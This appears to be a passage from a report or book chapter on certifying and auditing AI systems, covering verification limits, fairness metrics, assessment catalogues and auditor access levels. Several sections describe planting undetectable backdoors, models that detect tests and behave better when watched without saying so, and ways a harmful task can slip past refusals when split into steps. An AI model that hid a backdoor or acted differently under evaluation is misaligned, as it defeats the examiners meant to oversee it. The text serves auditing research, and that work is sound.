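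The set of possible inputs to a language model is easy to define but too large to test exhaustively. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try a number of texts proportional to that total. Knowing the weights can help, but verifiers for large networks usually gain their speed by being incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes. Their proofs are valid, but they often return no answer.

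*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that language models are poorly suited to one alternative, which is to build the model so that it can never enlarge a small change in the input by more than a fixed factor. The limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of 50 layers can enlarge a difference by at most 20%, the guarantee for the whole model still allows a factor of about 9,000. Tighter limits would prevent the sharp distinctions that some tasks require, such as the large change in output that should result from adding the word "not" to a sentence.

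### Flaws that no efficient inspection can find

Unintended complexity already makes models hard to inspect, and a dishonest provider can make matters worse by deliberately hiding a backdoor. A backdoor makes a model give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret alteration, but behave normally otherwise. For example, if a bank hired an outside firm to train its scoring model, the firm could plant a backdoor and sell loan applicants the small changes that turn a refusal into an approval.

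Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some backdoors, no efficient procedure can distinguish the tampered model from an untampered one noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The security of digital signatures depends on the same type of assumption.

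If the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, the result applies to any machine-learning model. If the examiner also has the architecture, the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for certain learning algorithms, which are not the standard way to train a large neural network. Their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore broader than what they proved for an examiner with full access. The full-access result is still striking, because a dishonest trainer who must use a prescribed algorithm and prescribed data can plant a backdoor by controlling only the random numbers used in training.

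That detail suggests a defence. An examiner could get a clean model by repeating the prescribed training with independently chosen random numbers, although this would be very expensive for a large model. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, two of the original team, proposed another defence with Shafer and Vafa in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). It removes backdoors without detecting them, but it requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, which would be hard to establish for photographs of moles.

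Another reply concerns backdoors planted in the better-known way, by slipping manipulated examples into the training data. As its title indicates, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) holds that these backdoors lack the cryptographic protection of the 2022 constructions. If so, the theorem is no reason to stop looking for them.

The theorem also does not invalidate formal proofs. If a verifier proves that no small change to a given loan application alters the decision, then no such change can trigger a backdoor. An examiner could in principle reject every model without such a proof, but this would also exclude nearly all models without backdoors, since most are too large or too irregular to verify.

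### What explanations can tell an examiner

Explanation methods, also known as explainable AI, are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer. For an image, the result is often a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. For a loan, it may be a list showing how much income, debt and other factors contributed to the score. These methods are well suited to exposing errors like that of the horse detector that relied on a watermark, because the heat map would highlight a corner of the photograph where there is no horse.

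Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, in *AI Certification: Empirical Investigations into Possible Cul-De-Sacs and Ways Forward*, summarise a 2024 study in which they and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. The experts considered explainable AI methods useful for identifying errors such as bias, and sometimes for communication among specialists, but did not think these methods could fully answer the question "Is this AI model safe to use?"

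Some of their reasons were practical. The methods can be difficult to apply, they need adapting to each type of data and model, and there is little guidance on when to use which. Large language models make these problems worse. A more basic problem is that the quality of an explanation is difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess objectively. An examiner can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but has no comparable test for the reasons behind the diagnosis. The experts also reported that explanations did not work when the relationships in the data were unknown or too complex, which is often why a company uses machine learning.

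Explanations can thus expose a fault in a model more easily than they can show that the model is sound. A heat map that highlights a watermark reveals a fault, but one that highlights the horse does not rule a fault out, since the model may use a different shortcut on the next photograph. Similarly, if an explanation lists an applicant's postcode as the main reason for the bank's refusal, that is grounds for an investigation, but a hundred sensible-looking explanations give the examiner little evidence about the decisions on other applicants.

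The study recorded expectations in fifteen interviews in Germany and did not measure performance, so it cannot establish permanent limits on what the methods can do. For certification, the experts placed more hope in formal verification and in systems whose decisions are transparent by design. Fresz and colleagues themselves expect certification to rely mainly on examining how companies develop their systems.

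### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research is more ambitious than methods that explain single answers. Its original aim was to work out the mechanisms inside a network, much as an engineer might reconstruct the design of an unfamiliar machine. A complete reconstruction would give an examiner the readable policy that a learned system otherwise lacks.

Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to understand models fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems and measuring the results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at the AI company Anthropic. That team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components,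 but it now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Examiners may learn less and less from reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the work takes place internally. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this trend as one reason why it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

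One of these tools translates the activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a snapshot of a language model's internal numbers in text, and another to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. In a benchmark with a model deliberately trained to misbehave, automated investigators did better with this tool than without it.

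However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and nothing in it directly requires the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings with independent methods. A simpler tool, the probe, has a comparable weakness. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise something in a network's internal activity, but it detects correlations and not necessarily causes, a problem listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). A probe for "this looks like a melanoma" might be responding to the ruler that doctors often place next to a suspicious mole. Both tools can give an examiner good leads, but their results are too unreliable to support a guarantee.

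Recent language models show signs of detecting tests more often than earlier ones did. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the translation tool and found cases in which the model had detected a test but its output did not mention it. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be, and adding more test cases of the same kind does not solve this problem.

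### What remains provable

Proofs are realistic for small components with well-defined inputs. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks to the competition, with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, which use a series of sensor measurements to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. An engineer can state useful properties for them, such as that the estimate must fall within an expected range when the readings do. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The small control systems in the table are also good candidates, because their proofs cover every state the system can be in, not just those close to a few examples.

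Some learning methods also have theoretical guarantees. *Yes we care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) proposes labels for these methods, modelled on the care labels in clothes, for customers who want to use a learned model as they would a washing machine. An expert database would record each method's guarantees, and tests would check whether a particular program meets them. For one family of statistical models, the label would show whether the program calculates probabilities exactly but slowly, or quickly but tends to over- or underestimate them. This is useful information that a certifier can confirm, but it describes the method, and a program can apply a method correctly to bad data.

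A small verified network can also screen the input to a larger one. The sentence classifiers in the table come from a project that proposes using them to check what people write before it reaches a chatbot. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The approach still needs much work, since 662 of the 1,080 properties turned out to be false. Even the 418 proofs start from sentences that a separate language model has already converted into numbers. They also cover only the region around paraphrases that the researchers had collected, so a question worded in a new way may fall outside it.

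The strongest guarantees often come from ordinary software around the model. If the bank keeps its old rule that instalments must not exceed forty per cent of income, and applies it after the model has given its score, no applicant can get a loan that breaks the rule, whatever the score. An examiner can verify this by reading a few lines of code and checking that no approval can bypass the rule. The guarantee holds even if the model is retrained or contains a backdoor.

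The mole app could have a similar rule that sends every user who reports a bleeding mole to a doctor. An examiner could prove that the app follows this rule, and the rule would protect some patients from the model's mistakes. It would not help patients whose melanomas do not bleed, so the examiner would still have to estimate how often the model is wrong about them.

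## How an expert examination proceeds, step by step

Tests can miss rare errors and proofs cover only small parts of a system, so an examiner usually has to combine several kinds of evidence. The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue, by Poretschkin and colleagues, is a guide of about 160 pages to doing this for a particular application. It often uses lending as an example, so the bank's software for scoring loan applicants is a convenient case to follow.

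### Describing the application and its risks

The provider begins by writing a short profile of the application. The profile covers what the software does, which data it receives, what it outputs, how much people supervise it and whether it continues to learn in use. It also lists the settings in which nobody should use the software.

Suppose the profile states that the software estimates how likely an applicant for a consumer loan is to repay, and that a loan officer makes the final decision. The certificate would then apply only to consumer loans where a loan officer makes that decision. A bank that used the same software for mortgages, or let it reject applicants automatically, could not rely on the certificate.

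The next step is to consider what could go wrong in six dimensions:

| Dimension | A possible failure in lending |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Applicants of one ethnic origin get worse scores without justification |
| Autonomy and control | Loan officers have no real opportunity to overrule the score |
| Transparency | Nobody can explain a refusal to the applicant |
| Reliability | The software gives confident scores to people unlike any in its training data |
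| Safety and security | Someone manipulates the data that the software relies on |
| Data protection | The software reveals details about past customers |

The provider rates the need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high, depending on the damage a failure could do. For the fairness dimension, Poretschkin and colleagues give automated lending as an example of a high rating and the prediction of machine failures as an example of a low one. A low rating ends the work on that dimension, which makes the examination cheaper. The factory's dent detector, for instance, could skip fairness. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low, because if errors did not matter, the user could replace the application with a random number generator.

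These ratings deserve close scrutiny, since a provider that underestimates a risk can avoid a whole chapter of questions.

Each remaining dimension consists of narrower risk areas. For fairness, the provider must identify the groups that the software might treat badly. It starts with the characteristics in German equal-treatment law, such as ethnic origin, gender, disability and age, and adds any others that matter in the particular setting. It must also explain which differences in treatment are acceptable. In an example from Poretschkin and colleagues, an insurance premium may reasonably depend on the customer's age, but car insurers should not charge men and women different prices.

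### From a vague requirement to a threshold

An examiner can test a promise that translations are "good enough" only if it is made measurable. Poretschkin and colleagues show how to do this with an example from the German Standardization Roadmap on AI, a set of recommendations from Germany's standards organisations. The example uses the BLEU score, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100, mainly by counting the short word sequences it shares with a human translation. The recommended minimum is 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, because more important texts should score higher.

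A threshold makes a requirement checkable, but it is useful only if the underlying measure captures the errors that matter. Suppose the correct translation of a sentence in a medical letter is "The doctor confirms that the patient is not allergic to penicillin or other antibiotics", and the software leaves out the word "not". Its version scores about 80 points on the standard BLEU formula, far above the medical threshold, although the error could kill the patient. An examiner of medical translations would need at least one further criterion, such as a limit on how often the software reverses the meaning of a sentence.

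Most applications have no agreed threshold. The Fraunhofer catalogue deliberately sets none, because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. The provider has to propose a measure and a target range and justify both for the intended use.

Schweighofer and colleagues take the first figures for TÜV Austria's minimum performance requirements from the business case and the law, then refine them through a risk analysis. Suppose the bank earns €500 on each loan that is repaid and loses €5,000 on each one that fails. It makes money only if customers repay more than ten of every eleven loans, so at least 91% of the software's approvals must be correct.

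This figure covers the bank's losses but not its applicants'. Software that approved only the safest 5% of applicants would meet it easily while turning away thousands of people who would have repaid. The risk analysis therefore has to add a limit on wrongful refusals.

The test must also be large enough. In an example from TÜV Austria with a required accuracy of 90%, a system that gets 94% of the cases right passes with 200 test cases but not with 100.

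A Swiss project has tried to connect requirements more closely with technical methods. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues drew on 38 documents about regulations and standards to compile more than 230 objectives and about 250 means of meeting them. One of their reliability measures is calibration. If the bank's software is well calibrated, about 90% of the applicants to whom it gives a 90% chance of repaying will repay. A list this long is hard to manage, and *AI Assessment in Practice* describes managing such a scheme with Jira, a program that companies use to track requirements and tasks.

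### Choosing a measure of fairness

Fairness is harder to turn into a threshold because several reasonable measures of it conflict. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay. Software that predicted every case correctly would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B.

This is unfair under a definition called statistical parity, which requires both groups to have the same approval rate, but fair under another, called equal opportunity, because applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups.

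The provider could equalise the approval rates by approving 700 people in each group. The software would then refuse 100 people in group A who would have repaid and approve 100 in group B who will default:

| | Perfect predictions | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 80% and 60% | 70% and 70% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay, A and B | 100% and 100% | 87.5% and 100% |
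| Share of approved loans that customers repay, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 86% |
| Wrong decisions out of 2,000 | 0 | 200 |

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. As long as the groups repay at different rates, even perfect predictions will violate statistical parity. Schweighofer and colleagues note that the two definitions are generally incompatible.

If group B repays less often because banks have long charged its members higher interest, accurate predictions will prolong the disadvantage. But a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. The repayment figures may also be misleading, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

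Leaving ethnic origin out of the data does not avoid the choice either. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that a model can often infer such characteristics from other information. The bank's model might infer ethnic origin from an applicant's postcode.

The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues lists 19 possible definitions of fairness. The provider chooses one or more, explains why they suit the application and shows that the choice is lawful. For a lending application, the resulting criterion might be that, among applicants who would repay, the approval rates for men and women differ by at most three percentage points. An examiner can test that, at least on past loans, but the catalogue gives no reason to prefer three points to one or five.

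Schweighofer and colleagues leave the question of what counts as fair to philosophy, law and politics, but in practice the provider often has to answer it to get its software certified. The examiner can reject a poorly justified answer, but the loan applicants may have had no say in it. They learn very little from a certificate that describes the software as "fair" without naming the definition used.

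### Collecting evidence and reaching a verdict

Once the provider has set the criteria, it must show that the software meets them. The Fraunhofer catalogue contains suggestions for four stages of an application's life: data, AI component, embedding and operation.

The bank's provider might first check whether the records of past loans include too few women and, if so, give those women's records more weight in training. It could also change the loss function to penalise unequal error rates, and then test the model on loans it has not seen. Next, it would test the complete application, because the surrounding software can also introduce unfairness. For instance, the bank's rule that instalments must not exceed forty per cent of income may exclude more women than men even if the model's scores are fair. Finally, the provider would plan how to monitor approvals once the software is in use.

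None of these measures is compulsory, and the provider can use others, but the measures it chooses must together reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The evidence consists of explanations of design decisions, test reports and descriptions of procedures.

The examiner then compares the evidence with the criteria in each risk area. A missed criterion does not automatically mean failure, but the provider has to record it. For each dimension, the remaining risk counts as negligible, acceptable but not negligible, or unacceptable.

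The last step is to weigh the dimensions against each other. Poretschkin and colleagues use the assessment of creditworthiness to show how the dimensions can conflict. More information about applicants usually makes predictions more accurate, but data protection and fairness are reasons to use less of it. The most accurate model may be one that even experts cannot interpret, and in lending it may be right to accept somewhat worse predictions from a model they can interpret. Giving employees more ways to intervene strengthens human control but may make the system easier to manipulate.

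The rules for the final verdict cover only the dimensions with a medium or high rating:

- If any remaining risk is unacceptable, the application fails.
- If all remaining risks are negligible, it passes.
- If some risks are acceptable but not negligible, it can pass only if the provider plausibly shows that they are unavoidable because of conflicts between the dimensions.

The third rule leaves a lot to the examiner's judgment. Suppose the provider chose an interpretable model that refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants, when a more complex one would refuse 3%. One examiner might accept the extra refusals for the sake of transparency, while another might argue that the provider could have found a model that was both interpretable and more accurate. Poretschkin and colleagues want the organisation to name someone who confirms such trade-offs and takes responsibility for the remaining risks,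 but two examiners could still disagree about whether a trade-off is acceptable.

### TÜV Austria's catalogue and ISO/IEC 42001

TÜV Austria's 2025 catalogue has three parts: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements are the core, with 13 sections ranging from defining the task to the user documentation.

The main difference from the Fraunhofer catalogue is that TÜV Austria always requires a statistical test on new cases. A Fraunhofer assessment can rely on the provider's own test reports, although the examiner may run further tests.

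The examination also covers the development process. Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that performance tests alone can settle the quality of an AI system. This is a shift of emphasis from a 2023 paper by Nessler and two colleagues, which attached little importance to training data if the finished system passed a proper test. The shift is notable because all three also worked on the 2025 catalogue.

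TÜV Austria's auditors have found faults that an accuracy figure alone would not have revealed, which helps to explain the shift. Some developers had trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but planned to use it throughout Europe. Others had used image filters to imitate certain operating conditions instead of collecting pictures under those conditions. Others had used machine learning where a few simple rules from an expert would have been enough.

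ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, covers the organisation, not the application. An auditor who applied it to the bank's provider would check, for example, who is responsible for AI risks, how the company assesses them and how it corrects problems.

The results of the three assessments therefore mean quite different things for the bank:

| Basis of the assessment | What a positive result asserts | What it leaves open |
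|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | For the described use, the remaining risks are negligible, or acceptable and unavoidable | Whether the examiner ran any tests; faults unrelated to AI, such as poor code quality |
| TÜV Austria's catalogue | The software met its minimum requirements in a test on new cases, and the provider developed it properly | How the software performs outside the defined domain |
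| ISO/IEC 42001 | The provider has a working system for managing AI | Whether this particular software is accurate, fair or secure |

None of these results proves that the software complies with the EU's AI Act. Schweighofer and colleagues state that TÜV Austria's certificate is neither part of an accredited scheme nor the official assessment under that law. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how strict the certificate is. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) noted in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* that TÜV Austria had published only a summary of its original catalogue, whereas anyone can read Fraunhofer's in full.

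The bank would ideally want evidence about both the software and the company behind it. Schweighofer and colleagues consider a management system, such as the one in ISO/IEC 42001, necessary in addition to technical assessment. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* reports that a working group on certification has called for certificates that combine the two.

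### An art installation on trial

Autischer and colleagues tried out the Fraunhofer catalogue on RIOT, an art installation. Visitors watch a film while a webcam records their faces, and the plot changes according to the emotions that the software detects. The software, EmoPy, was a good candidate because its code was public and fairly short, its makers had documented it well, and it was part of a larger system with a clear purpose.

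The trial covered two of the six dimensions, reliability and fairness. Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger concluded in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* that EmoPy was reliable enough for its limited purpose, but that its makers would have to improve the documentation and test its robustness before anyone could certify it. EmoPy did much worse on fairness. Its makers had not defined which groups might be at a disadvantage or how to measure fairness, and they had done too little analysis of possible bias.

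The main obstacle was that nobody was developing EmoPy any more. Its original developers answered questions, but there was no team to fill gaps in the documentation or correct faults. The examiners also found the catalogue cumbersome and some of its questions almost redundant. They give the effort only as "considerable time", so the trial does little to help a company estimate the cost.

For the follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the same researchers rebuilt the software so that they could improve it. The first rebuilt model failed the assessment because the data contained too little information about age, ethnic origin and other characteristics to judge fairness. The researchers changed the training and test data, improved the model and repeated the assessment. The new version was more accurate and met the criteria for both reliability and fairness.

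This is encouraging evidence that the catalogue can help developers improve a system, but it is weaker evidence for certification because the people who built the new version also assessed it. Some of the fairness data came from an adapted version of FairFace, software that estimates characteristics such as age and ethnic origin from photographs. Any errors in those estimates would affect the fairness results.

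The researchers call this a complete self-certification cycle, but they left out other dimensions with a medium rating for lack of time. Under the catalogue's rules, the system could not yet have received a positive overall verdict. They ran out of time after two dimensions even though the program was small and open-source, which suggests that a full examination takes a lot of work.

### A pilot in finance

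A trial in the financial industry is closer to the bank's situation. Brogle, Kallina and colleagues (2025) used it as a case study in *Context-specific certification of AI systems*, where they propose that third parties certify individual AI systems until regulation catches up with the technology.

The RAI Institute, which promotes responsible AI, describes a pilot at the Canadian financial company ATB Financial that is probably the same one. Its certification scheme applies to a particular use of AI and takes account of the industry, the system's function and local law. The institute reports that the pilot achieved its aims, including validating the scheme under real conditions. It brought in another company, FAIRLY AI, for the checks that required additional expertise.

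ATB was an unusually favourable case. The institute chose the company because its work on responsible AI was already mature, and the institute had itself supported that work. The pilot therefore shows that a well-prepared company can get through such an examination with help. It does not show how an average company would fare, or whether an examiner with no previous connection to the company would have reached the same result.

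### Applications built on foundation models

The examinations described so far rely on a provider that can answer questions about its model. But many providers now build on another company's general-purpose model, or foundation model. Suppose the bank's provider uses one to summarise the letters in which self-employed applicants explain their income. The provider did not train this model, and the company that did has no obligation to take part in the bank's examination.

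*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Fraunhofer approach to this situation. It distinguishes between the trustworthiness of the foundation model and that of the application. Mock and colleagues expect the model's makers to answer questions about it only under pressure from regulators or the market, because the makers have so much market power. They consider the trustworthiness of the application more urgent, and an examiner can investigate it without the maker's help.

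The argument starts from ordinary programming. When developers use code that an AI model has written, they can still test whether the finished program meets its specification, and the tests are as informative as they would be for code written by a person. In the same way, an examiner can test an application against its requirements whatever model it contains. Those requirements depend on the application's purpose, so lending software has to be fair whether or not it uses a foundation model.

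The steps therefore remain largely the same. The provider defines the task and its domain, analyses the risks, chooses measures, selects a foundation model, and then develops, tests and monitors the application. It can use published benchmarks to compare foundation models, but it also needs test data for its own task.

Restricting the task makes testing much easier. An examiner can systematically describe the letters that self-employed loan applicants write about their income, but it is practically impossible to do this for everything that people might type into a general chatbot. The examiner can then check how often the summaries of these letters misstate the income, and whether they change when the examiner changes only the applicant's name.

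These tests cannot show whether the maker obtained its training data lawfully or whether the model contains a backdoor. The original Fraunhofer catalogue also leaves a gap because it assumes that an application has one AI component. An examiner can use it to assess several components separately, but not to assess how they interact. In the bank's software, for example, a summary might reasonably leave out that an applicant's income is seasonal, but the omission could lead the scoring model to refuse the loan. The examiner would have to test the two models together to find out.

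Mock and colleagues also point out that applications of this kind are quick and easy to build, so developers may not bother with quality assurance. If they are right, examinations will be most useful for the applications whose providers have the least evidence to show.

### Do examiners only certify paperwork?

The Fraunhofer catalogue gives some support to the objection that such examinations certify paperwork. All eight of its measures against unfair results from a newly developed application require documentation, and only three also require tests. In the basic procedure, an expert judges whether the documentation is plausible, complete and appropriate. An application can pass before anyone uses it, based on a written plan for monitoring it later. Good documentation could therefore help a provider more than good engineering. Denzel and colleagues make the related criticism that existing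 schemes, including Fraunhofer's, are rather vague about concrete technical methods.

But documents can expose faults that don't show in a test result. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known model for detecting pneumonia, trained on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers divided the images at random into training and validation data, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both. The model could recognise features of individual patients, which made its results look better than they were. When the researchers later kept each patient's images in the same set, performance fell. An examiner could have spotted the mistake immediately by reading how the researchers had divided the images, but not from the original score alone.

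The bank's provider could make the same mistake if some customers had taken out several loans. Good records are therefore part of the evidence.

Records still cannot replace independent tests. When Autischer and colleagues tested their rebuilt emotion-recognition software, they found further problems, including inconsistent performance, that a review of the documents alone could have missed. Poretschkin and colleagues write that an examiner who runs independent tests provides more assurance than one who relies on the developer's results.

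The objection is therefore right about examinations in which the examiner only reads what the provider has written, but much weaker against those that include new tests. Both kinds can lead to a certificate under the same catalogue, so the bank should ask the certifier which tests the examiner ran and where the test cases came from.

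## What examiners need to see

An examiner who can only log in to the bank's software is in much the same position as the bank. The examiner knows more about testing and can try more cases, but cannot find out how the provider trained the model or what went wrong during training. An expert's access therefore largely determines what they can add to the user's own checks.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect the model's weights and internal computations and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code and the provider's own test results.

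### Inputs and outputs

Black-box access is enough to check most promises about error rates. A laboratory can run 30,000 new photographs through the mole app and count the harmful answers. It can also check some promises of equal treatment, for instance by submitting the same loan application under two different names.

An ordinary customer account may not be enough even for this. If the app accepts 50 photographs a day, the laboratory needs 600 days. The app also shows only its advice. An examiner who could see the underlying estimates would know whether the harmless moles scored 0.1% or 1.9%, just under the threshold at which the app advises seeing a doctor.

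*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works for every type of model. Some models can now detect a test, so the results are not guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, although the paper says they are. Casper and colleagues point out that a provider who knows the examiner's test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

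### The model's internals

Promises that a system resists manipulation are much harder to check from outside. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by an invisible amount moves the app's cancer estimate one tiny step up or down. If an examiner changes them all at random, most of the steps cancel out, and the estimate typically moves by about 388 steps, the square root of 150,528. If somebody chooses every change to lower the estimate, it falls by 150,528 steps, about 388 times as far.

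So if the worst possible change lowers the estimate by ten percentage points, a random one typically moves it by less than 0.03. An examiner could try random changes for years without coming near the harmful one. Real models are less regular, but random tests miss deliberate attacks on them for the same reason.

An examiner with the weights can work out the direction of all 150,528 nudges at once, using the same kind of calculation that adjusts the weights during training. Without the weights, the examiner can nudge the numbers one at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries for a single photograph, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the system being examined. A system that has withstood attacks that use the weights (white-box attacks) has therefore passed a harder test than one that has withstood only attacks made without them (black-box attacks).

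The other main reason examiners need white-box access is to train the model further. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the instructions. The examiner can find out by training a copy on some examples of complying with requests. This matters if customers may adapt the model or somebody might steal it.

Access to the internals also makes formal proofs and interpretability tools possible, within the limits described earlier.

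### Training data and records

An examiner cannot tell from the weights whether the provider had the right to use its training photographs, or whether those photographs included some of the test cases. To check either, the examiner needs the training data or reliable records of it. Records can also show how many versions the provider tried before it reported the best result.

Data access can also reduce the amount of testing needed, because it helps the examiner decide which small groups to test separately. For the mole app, a breakdown of the training photographs by skin tone would strongly suggest which skin tones to test separately.

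### Staff and internal documents

Some promises concern what people do. The bank's provider might promise that a loan officer makes every final decision, and the written procedure might require it, but interviews could reveal that officers have ninety seconds per application and almost never overrule the score. Incident reports and meeting minutes can show whether the provider knew of a fault and what it did about it.

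Interviews are weaker evidence than a count of errors, because employees can be mistaken or reluctant to embarrass their employer. But examiners could not learn about the ninety seconds by testing the software.

| What the examiner can see | Promises it helps to check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Error rates; equal error rates for known groups | Rare failures that somebody could trigger on purpose |
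| Model internals | Resistance to manipulation; absence of hidden abilities | Where the training data came from |
| Training data and records | Lawful data; separation of training and test cases | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
| Staff and internal documents | Human oversight; proper handling of known faults | How well the system performs |

### What providers say in reply

Casper and colleagues conclude that examinations needing close scrutiny require white-box and outside-the-box access, and that examiners should always disclose what access they had. Disclosure is hard to argue with, since "We found no backdoor" means very little from an examiner who could only send queries. The case for deeper access depends more on the claim being checked. Examining the weights would add little for a factory that wants to know how many dented doors its camera misses, but a lot for a bank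 worried about fraud.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, since a learned system's code does not contain the rules the system follows. But the argument doesn't extend to weights, training data or internal test results.

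Secrecy is a better objection to giving examiners access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. It also reports that thieves have taken AI research from at least two leading companies. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards.

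These are good reasons not to publish the material, but they are weaker reasons to withhold it from an examiner bound to confidentiality. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. Black-box access also doesn't protect every secret. If the bank's software were a simple points system that added up twenty weighted factors and a constant, an examiner could work out the entire formula from the exact scores of 21 well-chosen applications.

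Personal data needs more care, because the past borrowers in the bank's records never agreed to have their data examined. The examiner often does not need their names, for instance when checking whether the same customer appears in both the training and test data.

Some laws give authorities a right of access, but private examiners usually depend on the provider's consent. Brundage and colleagues therefore want examiners, like financial auditors, to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise, a provider with something to hide would do best to refuse.

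### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale for how far outsiders can rely on an examination. They designed it for companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Many of the authors work for organisations that assess AI or plan to, so they stand to benefit from demand for such work.

| Level | Access and duration | What a favourable result supports | What it can miss | Rough cost |
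|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | There are no glaring problems in the system examined | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, computing records, safety documents, staff interviews | Examiners confirmed the main claims from evidence they gathered themselves | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
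| 3, high | Years; all models, training data, documents and relevant staff | Most concealment would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Even a determined attempt at deception would have come to light | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

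The levels measure confidence in the finding, whether it is good or bad. An examiner could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The higher levels cover the whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Suppose the provider of the mole app offers a carefully tested version to clinics and an older one to the public. If an examiner sees only the clinic version, even an accurate report may mislead patients about the version they use. AI companies have many such variants, including internal models they never release. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still carry out a harmful task when other software splits the task into innocent-looking steps.

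Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 2 could be reached by mid-2026. The two highest levels were not yet feasible, but might become so in 2027 if large investments began soon.

Practice fell well short of this in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and those with more access generally still worked under confidential contracts and produced one-off assessments. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first examinations to reach level 1. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and some of its staff helped write the scale. For the review, it read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of a report in which Anthropic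 argued that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own.

Examiners have since gained deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six people, who were given company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

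### METR's assessment of Anthropic

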